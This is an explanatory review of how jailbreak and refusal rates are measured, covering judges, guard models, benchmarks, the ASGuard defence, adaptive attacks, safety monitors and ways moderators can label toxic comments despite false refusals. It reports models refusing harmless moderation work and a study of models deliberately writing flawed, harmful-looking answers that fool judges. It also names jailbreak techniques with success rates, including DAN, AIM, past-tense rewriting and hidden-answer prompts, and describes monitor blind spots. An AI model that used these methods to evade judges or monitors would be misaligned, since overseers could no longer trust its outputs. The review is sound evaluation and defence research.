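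For plain requests, keyword matching can give roughly the right total number of refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4's judgement on samples of responses, and the results differed by 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B.

Refusal suppression defeats this method because it bans the phrases that the program searches for. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, always with an apology. When the prompt bans apologies, the model still refuses 70, but 50 of those times it does so by changing the subject. The program finds only 20 refusals, so the jailbreak appears to raise compliance from 10% to 80%, when it actually rises only to 30%.

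Keyword matching can also make the opposite mistake. If a model playing a character apologised and then gave all the help the user wanted, the program would count the reply as a refusal.

The alternatives read the whole response. A *refusal classifier* is a model fine-tuned on human-labelled responses. A judge is usually a general-purpose model that follows written scoring instructions.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with human judgement on 7,040 hand-labelled responses, 16 for each of 440 harmful requests. Half of the responses were to the plain requests, and half were to versions rewritten using techniques such as persuasion, codes and other languages. The table shows each method's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

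| Method | Kappa | Time to score 440 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | About 0 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 13 seconds |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 112 seconds |

Fine-tuning let a small model match GPT-4o in a fraction of the time, but the comparison probably favours the fine-tuned models. Xie and colleagues trained them on 2,640 of the human labels and tested them on the other 4,400. Both sets contain responses to the same 440 requests, labelled by the same six people. A test with new requests might bring the scores closer together.

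The low kappa for keyword matching is compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding, because a program can miss some refusals, mistake about as many other answers for refusals, and still get the total right. Keyword matching is also likely to do worse on the rewritten requests, which often produce nonsense or evasive answers rather than a standard apology.

### Separating refusal from harm

Some researchers have used guard models to detect refusals, assuming that a harmful response complies with the request and a safe one refuses it. This fails for harmless requests. If someone asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, a helpful answer and a refusal are both safe, so a guard model can't distinguish them.

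Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *WILDGUARD*, therefore trained a guard model to make three separate decisions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Separate labels make it possible to distinguish these cases:

| Request | Response | Harmful response? | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Declines | No | Yes |
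| Harmful | Helps, with a warning | Yes | No |
| Harmful | Answers without giving any harmful help | No | No |
| Harmless | Declines | No | Yes |
| Harmless | Helps, with a warning | No | No |

An early version of the classifier made most of its mistakes on compliant answers that contained caveats, so Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more training examples. The finished model had an F1 score of 92.8 for detecting refusals on a test set of responses to harmful prompts and to safe prompts that look harmful. Keyword matching scored 71.0 and GPT-4 scored 98.1.

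Under this scheme, a model that labels a comment "hateful" and then lectures the moderator has complied, but Im and colleagues counted lectures as partial refusals. Xie and colleagues consider only whether the response substantially helps with the harmful request. If an answer opens with a refusal but then helps, they count it as compliance. If it opens with "Sure" but contains nothing useful, they count it as a refusal. Different studies can therefore report different refusal rates for the same responses, even if every judge makes no errors.

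People also find refusals easier to identify than harm. In Rao and colleagues' test set, agreement among three annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. An attack success rate is therefore less certain than a refusal rate, even when people do the labelling.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested how well seven guard models judge responses. They sent 538 risky Chinese queries, and 8,877 versions altered with jailbreaks, to four open models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger language models labelled the responses safe, unsafe or disputed, and three experts checked samples, taking more from the cases where these labelling models disagreed.

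By these reference labels, about 20% of the undisputed responses to altered queries were unsafe. What a particular judge would have reported follows from

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate),

where recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. The last column below applies this formula to the published error rates.

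| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, unclear cases counted as safe | 45% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, unclear cases counted as unsafe | 60% | 15% | 24% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

The same responses could therefore give an attack success rate of 7% or 64%, depending on the judge. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the true 20% only because its false alarms roughly offset the unsafe responses it misses.

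A judge's errors vary with the type of prompt, so using the same judge throughout a study doesn't remove the problem. PolyGuard flagged more than 98% of the safe responses to three persona prompts, including DAN. With PolyGuard as the judge, those jailbreaks would seem to work almost every time, and a defence against them would seem to fail.

These error rates come from Chinese text and may be lower in English. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes are disagreements about policy. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, a faithful translation of harmful text is unsafe, even when the user only wanted a translation. In one of their examples, YuFeng-XGuard labelled a translation safe when the sentence called smoking one of life's pleasures. This counts as a miss, but someone who holds the instruction-based view would agree with the label.

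### Answers that only look harmful

A judge can also be wrong when the model deliberately gives a useless answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answered a harmful request by explaining how to make two chemicals that don't exist. A user would learn nothing dangerous from such an answer, but an automatic judge would probably score it as a successful jailbreak.

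Researchers told more than 80 models to write harmful-sounding answers with deliberate flaws, then gave the answers to eight established judges. These answers fooled all the judges, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss real harm too. Probes of a model's activations could detect the deception.

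It is unclear how much faked answers inflate published attack success rates. The judges saw fakes that models had been told to write. When the researchers explicitly let models choose between refusing, complying and faking, some models, such as GPT-5, almost never faked an answer, while others often did. Ordinary jailbreak tests don't offer that explicit choice. The researchers also didn't test labelling, where a deliberately wrong answer would be much harder to notice than a refusal.

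### What the benchmarks standardised

Early jailbreak studies each chose their own requests and way of counting success. This alone means that the success rates Wei and colleagues report can't be compared with those Shen and colleagues report.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers common sets of harmful requests, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and rules for what counts as success. Yang and colleagues credit HarmBench with checking whether a response fulfils the harmful request instead of searching for refusal phrases. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, standardised the scoring of response quality as well as willingness to answer.

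Other benchmarks measure refusals of safe requests. *XSTest* (2023) consists of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It attributes models' refusals of these prompts to "lexical overfitting", an excessive reaction to particular words. System prompts changed the models' behaviour but did not consistently make them safe without also causing false refusals.

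By the time Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's prompts. They automated the process to get more and harder prompts. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five safe ones that other models might refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 safe prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

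Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same trade-off. Refusals on the hard subset of safe prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

Cui and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and most increased refusals of both toxic and safe prompts. A system prompt telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe made it refuse about 35% more of the toxic prompts and about 55% more of the safe ones. On Mistral's large model, the same system prompt increased refusals of toxic prompts by about 20% and of safe prompts by only about 10%. Whether a defence is worth using can therefore depend on the model.

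Some refusals on OR-Bench may be correct, because some of its prompts may still be toxic. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% would be toxic after it, and they estimate that the actual share is lower. But 1.8% of 80,000 prompts is 1,440, which is more than the whole hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so these could make up a noticeable part of the hard subset even if they are rare overall.

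### ASGuard: one defence followed through its tests

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) describes a defence against a single jailbreak, which rewrites a harmful request in the past tense so that it looks like a question about history. The researchers tested the defence on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, each rewritten 20 times, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

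They built the defence in three steps:

1. They compared a model's internal processing when the attack worked and when it failed, and identified attention heads that contributed only when it worked. Switching these heads off lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.
2. They trained a set of multipliers that strengthen or weaken the output of these heads, so that the model refused the past-tense requests.
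3. They fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, and then removed them. The aim was for the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't rely on the vulnerable heads.

These are the results before and after the defence. The safe prompts are OR-Bench's hard subset, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of safe prompts | MMLU score |
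|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 88.5% → 96.4% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 8% | 79.5% → 98.0% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 96.7% → 99.0% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 9% | 92.5% → 97.5% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The defence clearly worked against the past-tense attack and left the models' general knowledge intact. The abstract also describes it as "minimizing over refusal", which is hard to reconcile with the table, where refusals of safe prompts more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen. These prompts are unusually difficult because they look dangerous, so the models would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests. But comments sent for moderation also look dangerous, so the defence might increase refusals there too.

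Whether ASGuard is better than the alternatives depends on how much weight false refusals get. Park and colleagues compared it with several existing methods, and these are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Defence | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of safe prompts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 12.9% | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuning on a mix with 30% past-tense refusals | 0% | 98.5% | 58.7 |
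| Circuit breakers (redirect harmful activations) | 47% | 13.1% | 35.5 |
| RepBend (alters activations through training) | 30% | 12.2% | 40.6 |
| ASGuard | 8% | 70.5% | 58.8 |

The overall score averages the drop in attack success, in percentage points, with a combined rating of the changes in toxic refusals, safe refusals and MMLU. ASGuard scores barely higher than a model that refuses 98.5% of safe prompts, which Park and colleagues call practically unusable. RepBend lowered attack success by 21 points without refusing more safe prompts, but it scores much lower, partly because it also refused slightly fewer toxic prompts. A moderator would probably prefer RepBend to either of the two top-scoring models.

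Park and colleagues also tested the defence against other attacks. The attack success rate against Llama fell from 15% to 1% for GCG, which adds a string of optimised characters to the request, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, another published jailbreak. They see this as evidence that the protection generalises, but the model could also be refusing more of everything, as its responses to the safe prompts suggest.

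Another limitation is that the requests used to build the defence and those used to test it came from the same set of 100. The models may have learned something about these particular requests, so the attack success rate could be higher on new ones.

### Attackers who adapt

GCG, LogiBreak and the past-tense attack all existed before ASGuard, so none of them was designed to get around it. A real attacker can study a defence, or just keep trying, and change the prompt until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is based on this principle, and its main result is that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

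A simple inequality shows why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness. Let *ASR(a)* be the success rate of attack *a* against a defended model, and let *A* be all the attacks a person could use. For any attack *a*₀ that the developer happened to test,

*ASR(a₀)* ≤ the highest *ASR(a)* over all *a* in *A*.

The developer reports the left side, but an attacker who can choose freely gets something closer to the right side. The gap can be large, as Yang and colleagues' data show. These rates exclude disputed responses and are averages over the four models, which had no external filters and had their reasoning switched off:

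| Prompt | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Original query | 1.8% |
| Refusal suppression | 6.2% |
| DAN | 13.4% |
| AIM | 22.2% |
| Answer hidden in the first characters of separate pieces of text | 91.0% |

Someone who tested these models only with refusal suppression would conclude that they were quite robust. (The hidden-answer prompts used only half of the original queries, but that can't explain a difference of 85 points.)

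The table also includes a more recent measurement of refusal suppression than the 2023 experiments. Refusal suppression more than tripled the share of unsafe answers, but from a very low level, and most responses were still safe. The comparison is fair because Yang and colleagues applied refusal suppression to all 538 original queries.

### Counting the attacker's effort

Adaptive attacks take repeated attempts, which an ordinary attack success rate ignores. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

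1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, a defence that stops 95% of single attempts would let a person with 20 attempts through about 64% of the time. Attempts on the same request aren't independent, so this is a rough estimate, but it shows why studies need to report the number of attempts along with the success rate.

Menon and Cheng propose a score that takes this into account. An attack that fails gets 0, and one that succeeds gets

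1 − 0.2 × (extra calls to the model / maximum number of extra calls)².

An attack that works the first time scores 1, and one that uses all its calls scores 0.8. The new attack success rate is the average score over all requests. Menon and Cheng reason that each extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

Menon and Cheng tested the score on three small open models. It lowers an attack's success rate according to the share of its call limit that the attack used. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 60% of requests to Zephyr 7B and scored 48%. Its score was exactly 80% of its success rate on all three models, because Menon and Cheng treated every success as having used all 20 calls. GCG was allowed 250 calls and lost only about 15%, so the score penalised 20 calls more than a much larger number. Reporting the success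 rate after 1, 5 and 20 attempts would be simpler and would avoid choosing a penalty.

A defence that watches for repeated calls could also flag moderators, because a moderation program sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, many containing abuse, and might look like an attacker trying variations. The studies of attack cost don't test whether a provider could tell the two apart.

### Monitors that catch what the model refuses

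Providers often add a *monitor*, which checks each request separately from the model's own decision to refuse. Examples include filters built on guard models and probes that read the model's activations. Developers normally report the share of harmful requests a monitor catches, but catching a request adds no protection if the model would have refused it anyway.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Karne gave each version to the main model, Gemma 4 31B, eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones.

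Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless chats. These are the shares of the indirect requests that each guard model caught:

| Guard model | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 caught roughly 94 of the 647 requests, but Gemma would have refused about 80 of those anyway. Across all wordings, the monitors caught 1.1 to 6.4 times as large a share of refused requests as of answered ones. Combining monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

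Karne argues that both the model and the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one test, shifting Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with blunt wording, without changing the text, raised the share of answered requests it flagged from 26% to 100%. This is good causal evidence that explicitness affects the verdict.

The finding is also a problem for moderators, because a comment full of slurs is explicit even when the instruction is only to label it. A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary chats might flag far more moderation requests, since few ordinary chats contain pasted abuse. Training may fix part of the problem. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests of varying explicitness, the model caught 89% of the answered requests, up from 24%.

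### A filter that blocks role-play wording

Suppose a vendor adds a filter that blocks any prompt telling the model to act as someone. The vendor tests the filter on 400 jailbreaks and 600 harmless requests. For simplicity, assume the model itself never refuses a harmless request.

| Type of request | Number | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 300 | 120 succeed | 0 succeed |
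| Other jailbreaks | 100 | 20 succeed | 20 succeed |
| Ordinary harmless questions | 500 | 0 blocked | 10 blocked |
| Moderation requests | 100 | 0 blocked | 80 blocked |

The attack success rate falls from 35% (140 of 400) to 5% (20 of 400). If the vendor measures false refusals only on ordinary questions, it finds a rate of 2%, and the filter looks excellent.

But 80 of the 100 moderators had started their prompts by giving the model the role of a content moderator, and the filter blocks all 80 prompts. Including the moderation requests raises the overall false-refusal rate to 15%, which might lead the vendor to investigate. In real traffic, though, moderation requests could easily be only 1% of harmless requests. The overall rate would then be about 2.8%, and the vendor could miss that the filter blocks 80% of moderation requests.

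The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because attackers can drop the role-play wording once they learn about the filter. If their new prompts work as often as the other jailbreaks did, 60 of the 300 will succeed, and the attack success rate will rise to 80 out of 400, or 20%. Moderators can drop the wording too, but they may never learn why the provider blocked them.

### Do the benchmarks include moderation tasks?

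The best-known tests of false refusals would probably miss this failure. Rao and colleagues list the ten types of safe prompt in XSTest, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. None is a request to label text that the user supplies.

The OR-Bench examples that Cui and colleagues print are also self-contained questions, such as one about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries. A few of the benchmark's 80,000 prompts may include text to classify, but the method for generating them was designed to produce safe requests that resemble harmful ones, rather than safe requests that contain harmful text, as moderation tasks do.

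Neither SORRY-Bench nor Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes harmless requests. Yang and colleagues' scoring rules allow a response that repeats harmful content to count as safe if it is clearly part of moderation, but the rules apply only to answers to risky queries.

The closest tests come from research on false refusals. For example, Maskey and colleagues applied ordinary language tasks to alarming text, and Im and colleagues used a rewriting task. Neither has become a standard test for new defences, so a developer can report a low false-refusal rate on both XSTest and OR-Bench without having measured how the defence affects moderators.

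A benchmark for these defences could pair each abusive comment with two instructions, one asking for a label and the other asking for more comments like it. Moderators need a defence that blocks only the request for more abuse. If the model refuses both, the defence is reacting to the comment rather than the instruction. Repeating each pair with and without a moderator role would also show whether a filter is blocking role-play wording.

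## How can harmful text be classified without these prompts?

A plain prompt that defines the category and lists the allowed labels is probably enough for many labelling projects. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task and running each three times. Only one of the 756,000 responses was unusable, even though the models called nearly 80% of the tweets offensive.

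Reiter and colleagues took their tweets from the Davidson dataset. In Im and colleagues' study, every model refused to rewrite at least 2.7% of the comments it received from that dataset. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, and Reiter and colleagues got a usable label from it on all 108,000 attempts. It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Im and colleagues kept only toxic comments and asked for rewrites with a one-sentence instruction, whereas Reiter and colleagues asked for labels and supplied definitions and an example. Reiter and colleagues also didn't test Claude or Gemini, and the tweets are old enough that the models may have been trained on them.

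When a plain prompt fails, the best alternative depends on the cause:

| Approach | Refusals by the model | Provider filter | Poor labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | May reduce them | No effect | Helps some models and harms others |
| Fixed set of labels | Removes most of them | No effect | Doesn't fix them and can hide them |
| Provider settings | No effect | May stop the blocking | No effect |
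| Guard model on the moderator's own hardware | Rarely a problem | Avoids it | Depends on how well its rules match the site's |
| Refusal probability as a score | Uses them as evidence | Avoids it, with an open model | Needs labelled examples |
| Training against false refusals | Can reduce them | No effect | Not tested |

### Definitions in the prompt

The best-known result in favour of definitions comes from *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 rated 1,000 comments for toxicity. Human raters had judged half of them toxic. The standard prompt defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave the discussion. Without that definition, recall fell from 0.84 to 0.12, while precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 600 comments with the definition and about 70 without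 it.

GPT-3.5 scored each comment from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted high scores as toxic. Some of the drop in recall may have occurred only because GPT-3.5 gave lower scores when it had no definition. A lower cut-off might have recovered part of the loss.

Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues found in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (2023) that definitions could also make labels worse. The table shows how much each model's F1 score changed, as a percentage of its score without definitions.

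| Dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | +26% | −18% | −20% |
| Implicit Hate | +13% | +17% | +5% |
| ToxicSpans | −7% | +1% | +14% |

Roy and colleagues got larger gains, of 20% to 30%, by telling the models which group a post targeted. A moderator can't count on the same benefit, because human annotators supplied the targets. In the Implicit Hate data, every harmless post also had the target "none", which revealed which posts were harmless.

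These models are now outdated, but newer evidence is also mixed. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions, most from research papers and platform policies, into 14 elements, such as the target, the attributes under attack and the possibility of implicit hate. They combined these elements into new definitions and tested them with three small open models. The scores below are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, out of 100.

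| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
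| Flan-T5 XL | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Using the dataset's own definition beat using none in only four of the nine cases. The last column overstates what a moderator would gain, because it shows the score for the best of many definitions, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. Llama's high score on HateCheck without a definition may also be misleading, since Melis and colleagues suspect that the dataset was in the model's training data.

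Adding a specific element to the definition helped most with the errors that element addressed. When the definition said that attacks on someone's personality or opinions don't count as hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless statements fell from 35% to 23%, but its error rate on two classes of hateful statement rose from about 20% to 29%. A site should still define its categories, because otherwise the model applies a definition the site didn't choose. The site also needs to test the wording on its own comments.

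A model given definitions may still lack the context it needs to judge a comment. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and compared its decisions with those of the human moderators. In the median community, it caught only 40% of the comments that moderators had removed. It did worse than chance on r/askscience, where judging a comment often takes specialist knowledge.

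In a later test, Kumar and colleagues took comments that GPT-3.5 had misclassified and showed it the comment each one was replying to. This corrected 35% of the errors. Because they used only misclassified comments, the test could not measure how often the added context would make a correct label wrong. Most of the corrections were to harmless comments that the model had flagged, and the context rarely helped it find abuse it had missed.

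### Fixed labels and label probabilities

A prompt can ask for one of two labels, but the model may still write something else. Software can prevent this by allowing only certain tokens at each step, a method called *constrained decoding*. If each label is a single token, the chance of getting label *a* becomes

*P(a)* / (sum of *P* over all allowed labels),

where *P* is the probability the model originally gave each token.

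Suppose the holiday-photo comment makes a model 90% likely to open with an apology, 7% likely to answer "non-toxic" and 3% likely to answer "toxic". Allowing only the two labels removes the apology and raises the probability of "non-toxic" to 0.07/0.10, or 70%. The program then receives the wrong label, with nothing to show that the two labels had only 10% of the original probability. A moderator who can read the token probabilities should record the combined original probability of the two labels and pass the comment to a person when it is small.

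Melis and colleagues used constrained decoding for Mistral because it had often refused to answer. When the models were given no definition, Mistral scored highest of the three on Measuring Hate Speech and lowest on Learning from the Worst. Forced labels can therefore be good or barely better than guessing, depending on the posts. The scores cover all posts together, so they don't show how accurate Mistral was on the ones it would have refused to label.

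Commercial services may restrict the format without forcing an answer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes responses follow a schema, which can include a fixed list of labels. The model can still refuse for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the refusal arrives in a separate field, so a program doesn't have to search the response for apologies. For a labelling study, an explicit refusal is better than a label forced from a model that was about to refuse. The program also needs to check for answers that stopped early at the length limit, since these may not match the schema.

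Label probabilities have another use, which is to adjust how strict a classifier is. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the score can be

score = logit("unsafe") − logit("safe"),

where a *logit* is the raw number that the model computes for each token before converting it to a probability. A site that wants to miss less abuse can flag comments at a lower score, and one that worries about wrongful removals can set a higher one.

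If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the moderator can ask the model for a rating instead. When Kumar and colleagues classified comments as toxic if GPT-4 rated them 2 or more out of 10, they caught 95% of toxic comments with a precision of 58%. When they required a rating of 10, they caught only 25%, but precision rose to 94%.

A model's stated confidence is less useful for finding wrong labels. Reiter and colleagues found that it differed by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points from how often the labels matched those from another version of the task. It differed more from how often the labels matched the human majority, by 16 points for offensive language and 11 for hate speech. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

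### Provider filters

No prompt or label format can switch off a filter that runs outside the model. On Azure OpenAI, a moderator should check which severity levels the filter blocks for hate and violence, and whether the optional classifier for prompt attacks is on. The provider is more likely to agree to different settings if the request explains the task and includes the error codes from a pilot. Even with different settings, the model may still refuse to classify some of the comments that the filter now lets through.

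The other solution is to run an open model on hardware that the moderator controls. The comments then don't pass through a provider's filter, and the model won't change during a study unless the moderator replaces it. The moderator has to pay for the hardware and maintain it, which may be too much for a small forum.

If the provider's filter blocks only a few comments, having a person label them is probably easier than either solution. Retrying them on another model also works, as long as you record which model produced each label.

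### Guard models as classifiers

A guard model classifies text instead of holding a conversation, so hostile text is its normal input and it should rarely refuse. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, found that the original Llama Guard always answered either "safe" or "unsafe".

Many guard models learn a fixed set of harm categories in training. If a forum bans personal insults and the guard model's categories don't include them, the model may label an insult safe even when it is working as intended. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the user writes, so a moderator can change the rules without retraining the model. The policy can cover cases that chat models often get wrong, for example by stating that quoting an insult to report it is allowed.

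Tests by Karne and by Yang and colleagues suggest that current guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, miss a lot of harmful text. But the tests used chatbot requests and responses, so the results may not predict how well these models classify forum comments. A comment like "You are a worthless idiot" makes no request and contains no dangerous instructions, so a guard model trained mainly on chatbot conversations might classify it differently from a human moderator. Before choosing a model, a moderator can test a guard model and a chat model on the same human-labelled comments.

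### Refusal as a signal

A model's refusals can help identify toxic text if the model tends to refuse such text. Hu and colleagues first tested this by generating 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and counting how many began with a refusal phrase. This refusal rate separated toxic from harmless prompts with about 80% accuracy.

Classifying prompts by how often a model refused them across 100 responses caught no toxic prompts when only 1% of harmless prompts were allowed to be flagged. This is probably because the model refused some harmless prompts nearly every time, so no cut-off would exclude them. Generating 100 responses per prompt would also be far too slow for a busy site.

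Their solution was to read the model's scores for the first token of its response, which requires no finished answer. A prompt can raise the score for "Cannot" even when the model goes on to comply. Their detector, MULI, uses all the possible first tokens:

score = **w** · **f** + *b*.

Here **f** contains the log-odds of each token, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), after rescaling. The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from a logistic regression on prompts labelled by people. The regression also pushes the weights of unhelpful tokens towards zero. The table shows the share of toxic prompts that each method caught in two collections of chatbot conversations, at a fixed rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.

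| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% | 66.9% |
| "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard | 49.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% | 63.7% |

Low false-alarm rates matter when toxic text is rare. If 1% of prompts are toxic, MULI's ToxicChat results imply that about 45% of flagged prompts would be toxic at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 81% at a rate of 0.1%. But at the 0.1% rate, MULI would miss more than half of the toxic prompts.

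MULI's performance comes mostly from the regression. The score for "Cannot" alone performed far worse, and the regression gave "Sorry" little weight after training on all the ToxicChat examples. So MULI is better described as a classifier trained on a model's first-token scores than as a direct measure of refusal.

The comparison also favours MULI because it was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test. A version trained on ToxicChat caught only 31.3% of the toxic LMSYS prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about half as many as OpenAI's tool. The ToxicChat figures at the 0.1% rate are also imprecise, because that rate allows fewer than five false alarms among 4,721 harmless prompts.

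A moderator could adapt MULI by giving an open model each comment and training a similar regression on human labels. This would need its own validation, because Hu and colleagues tested MULI on prompts to a chatbot. They also didn't check whether it works equally well for different demographic groups. Im and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse comments about nationality and religion, and a detector built on refusal scores could show the same pattern.

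Compressing the model to use less memory may undo much of the benefit, and a small group with limited hardware would probably want a compressed version. In a comparison of different models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 caught 44% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but a compressed version caught 18%.

### Training models to refuse less

Developers can also try to remove false refusals during training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace them to how training on one prompt affects another. If a developer trains a model to refuse prompt *x*, then for another prompt *x′*, approximately,

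change in the probability of refusing *x′* ∝ *K(x′, x)*,

where *K* measures how strongly a training step on *x* carries over to *x′*. In the models they tested, *K* was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look toxic. Teaching a model to refuse the first kind therefore also made it refuse the second.

Lu and colleagues' method, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, adds a step before safety training. This step uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless ones that look toxic to train the model to separate its activations for the two groups at a middle layer. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 normal examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe responses.

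| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% |

The first figure in each cell is for safety training alone, and the second is for safety training with the extra step. False refusals fell sharply with little loss of safety, though Llama's score on one knowledge test dropped from 45% to 39%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed some evasive answers.

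The benefit may not extend to moderation. The harmless prompts in the extra step only looked toxic, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, whereas a moderation request often contains text that really is toxic. Separating harmless prompts from toxic ones could even place such a request on the toxic side. To help moderators, a developer could add pairs of prompts that contain the same hateful comment and differ only in the instruction. Most customers of commercial services can't use this method because it requires retraining the model.

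### A procedure for a labelling study

A study can be unreliable even if the model labels every comment. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, the estimated share of hate speech in the same 3,000 tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version of the task. The estimates averaged 18.6% with GPT-5.4 and 39.8% with GPT-4o mini. Even with one model, presenting six tweets at a time instead of one could raise or lower the estimate.

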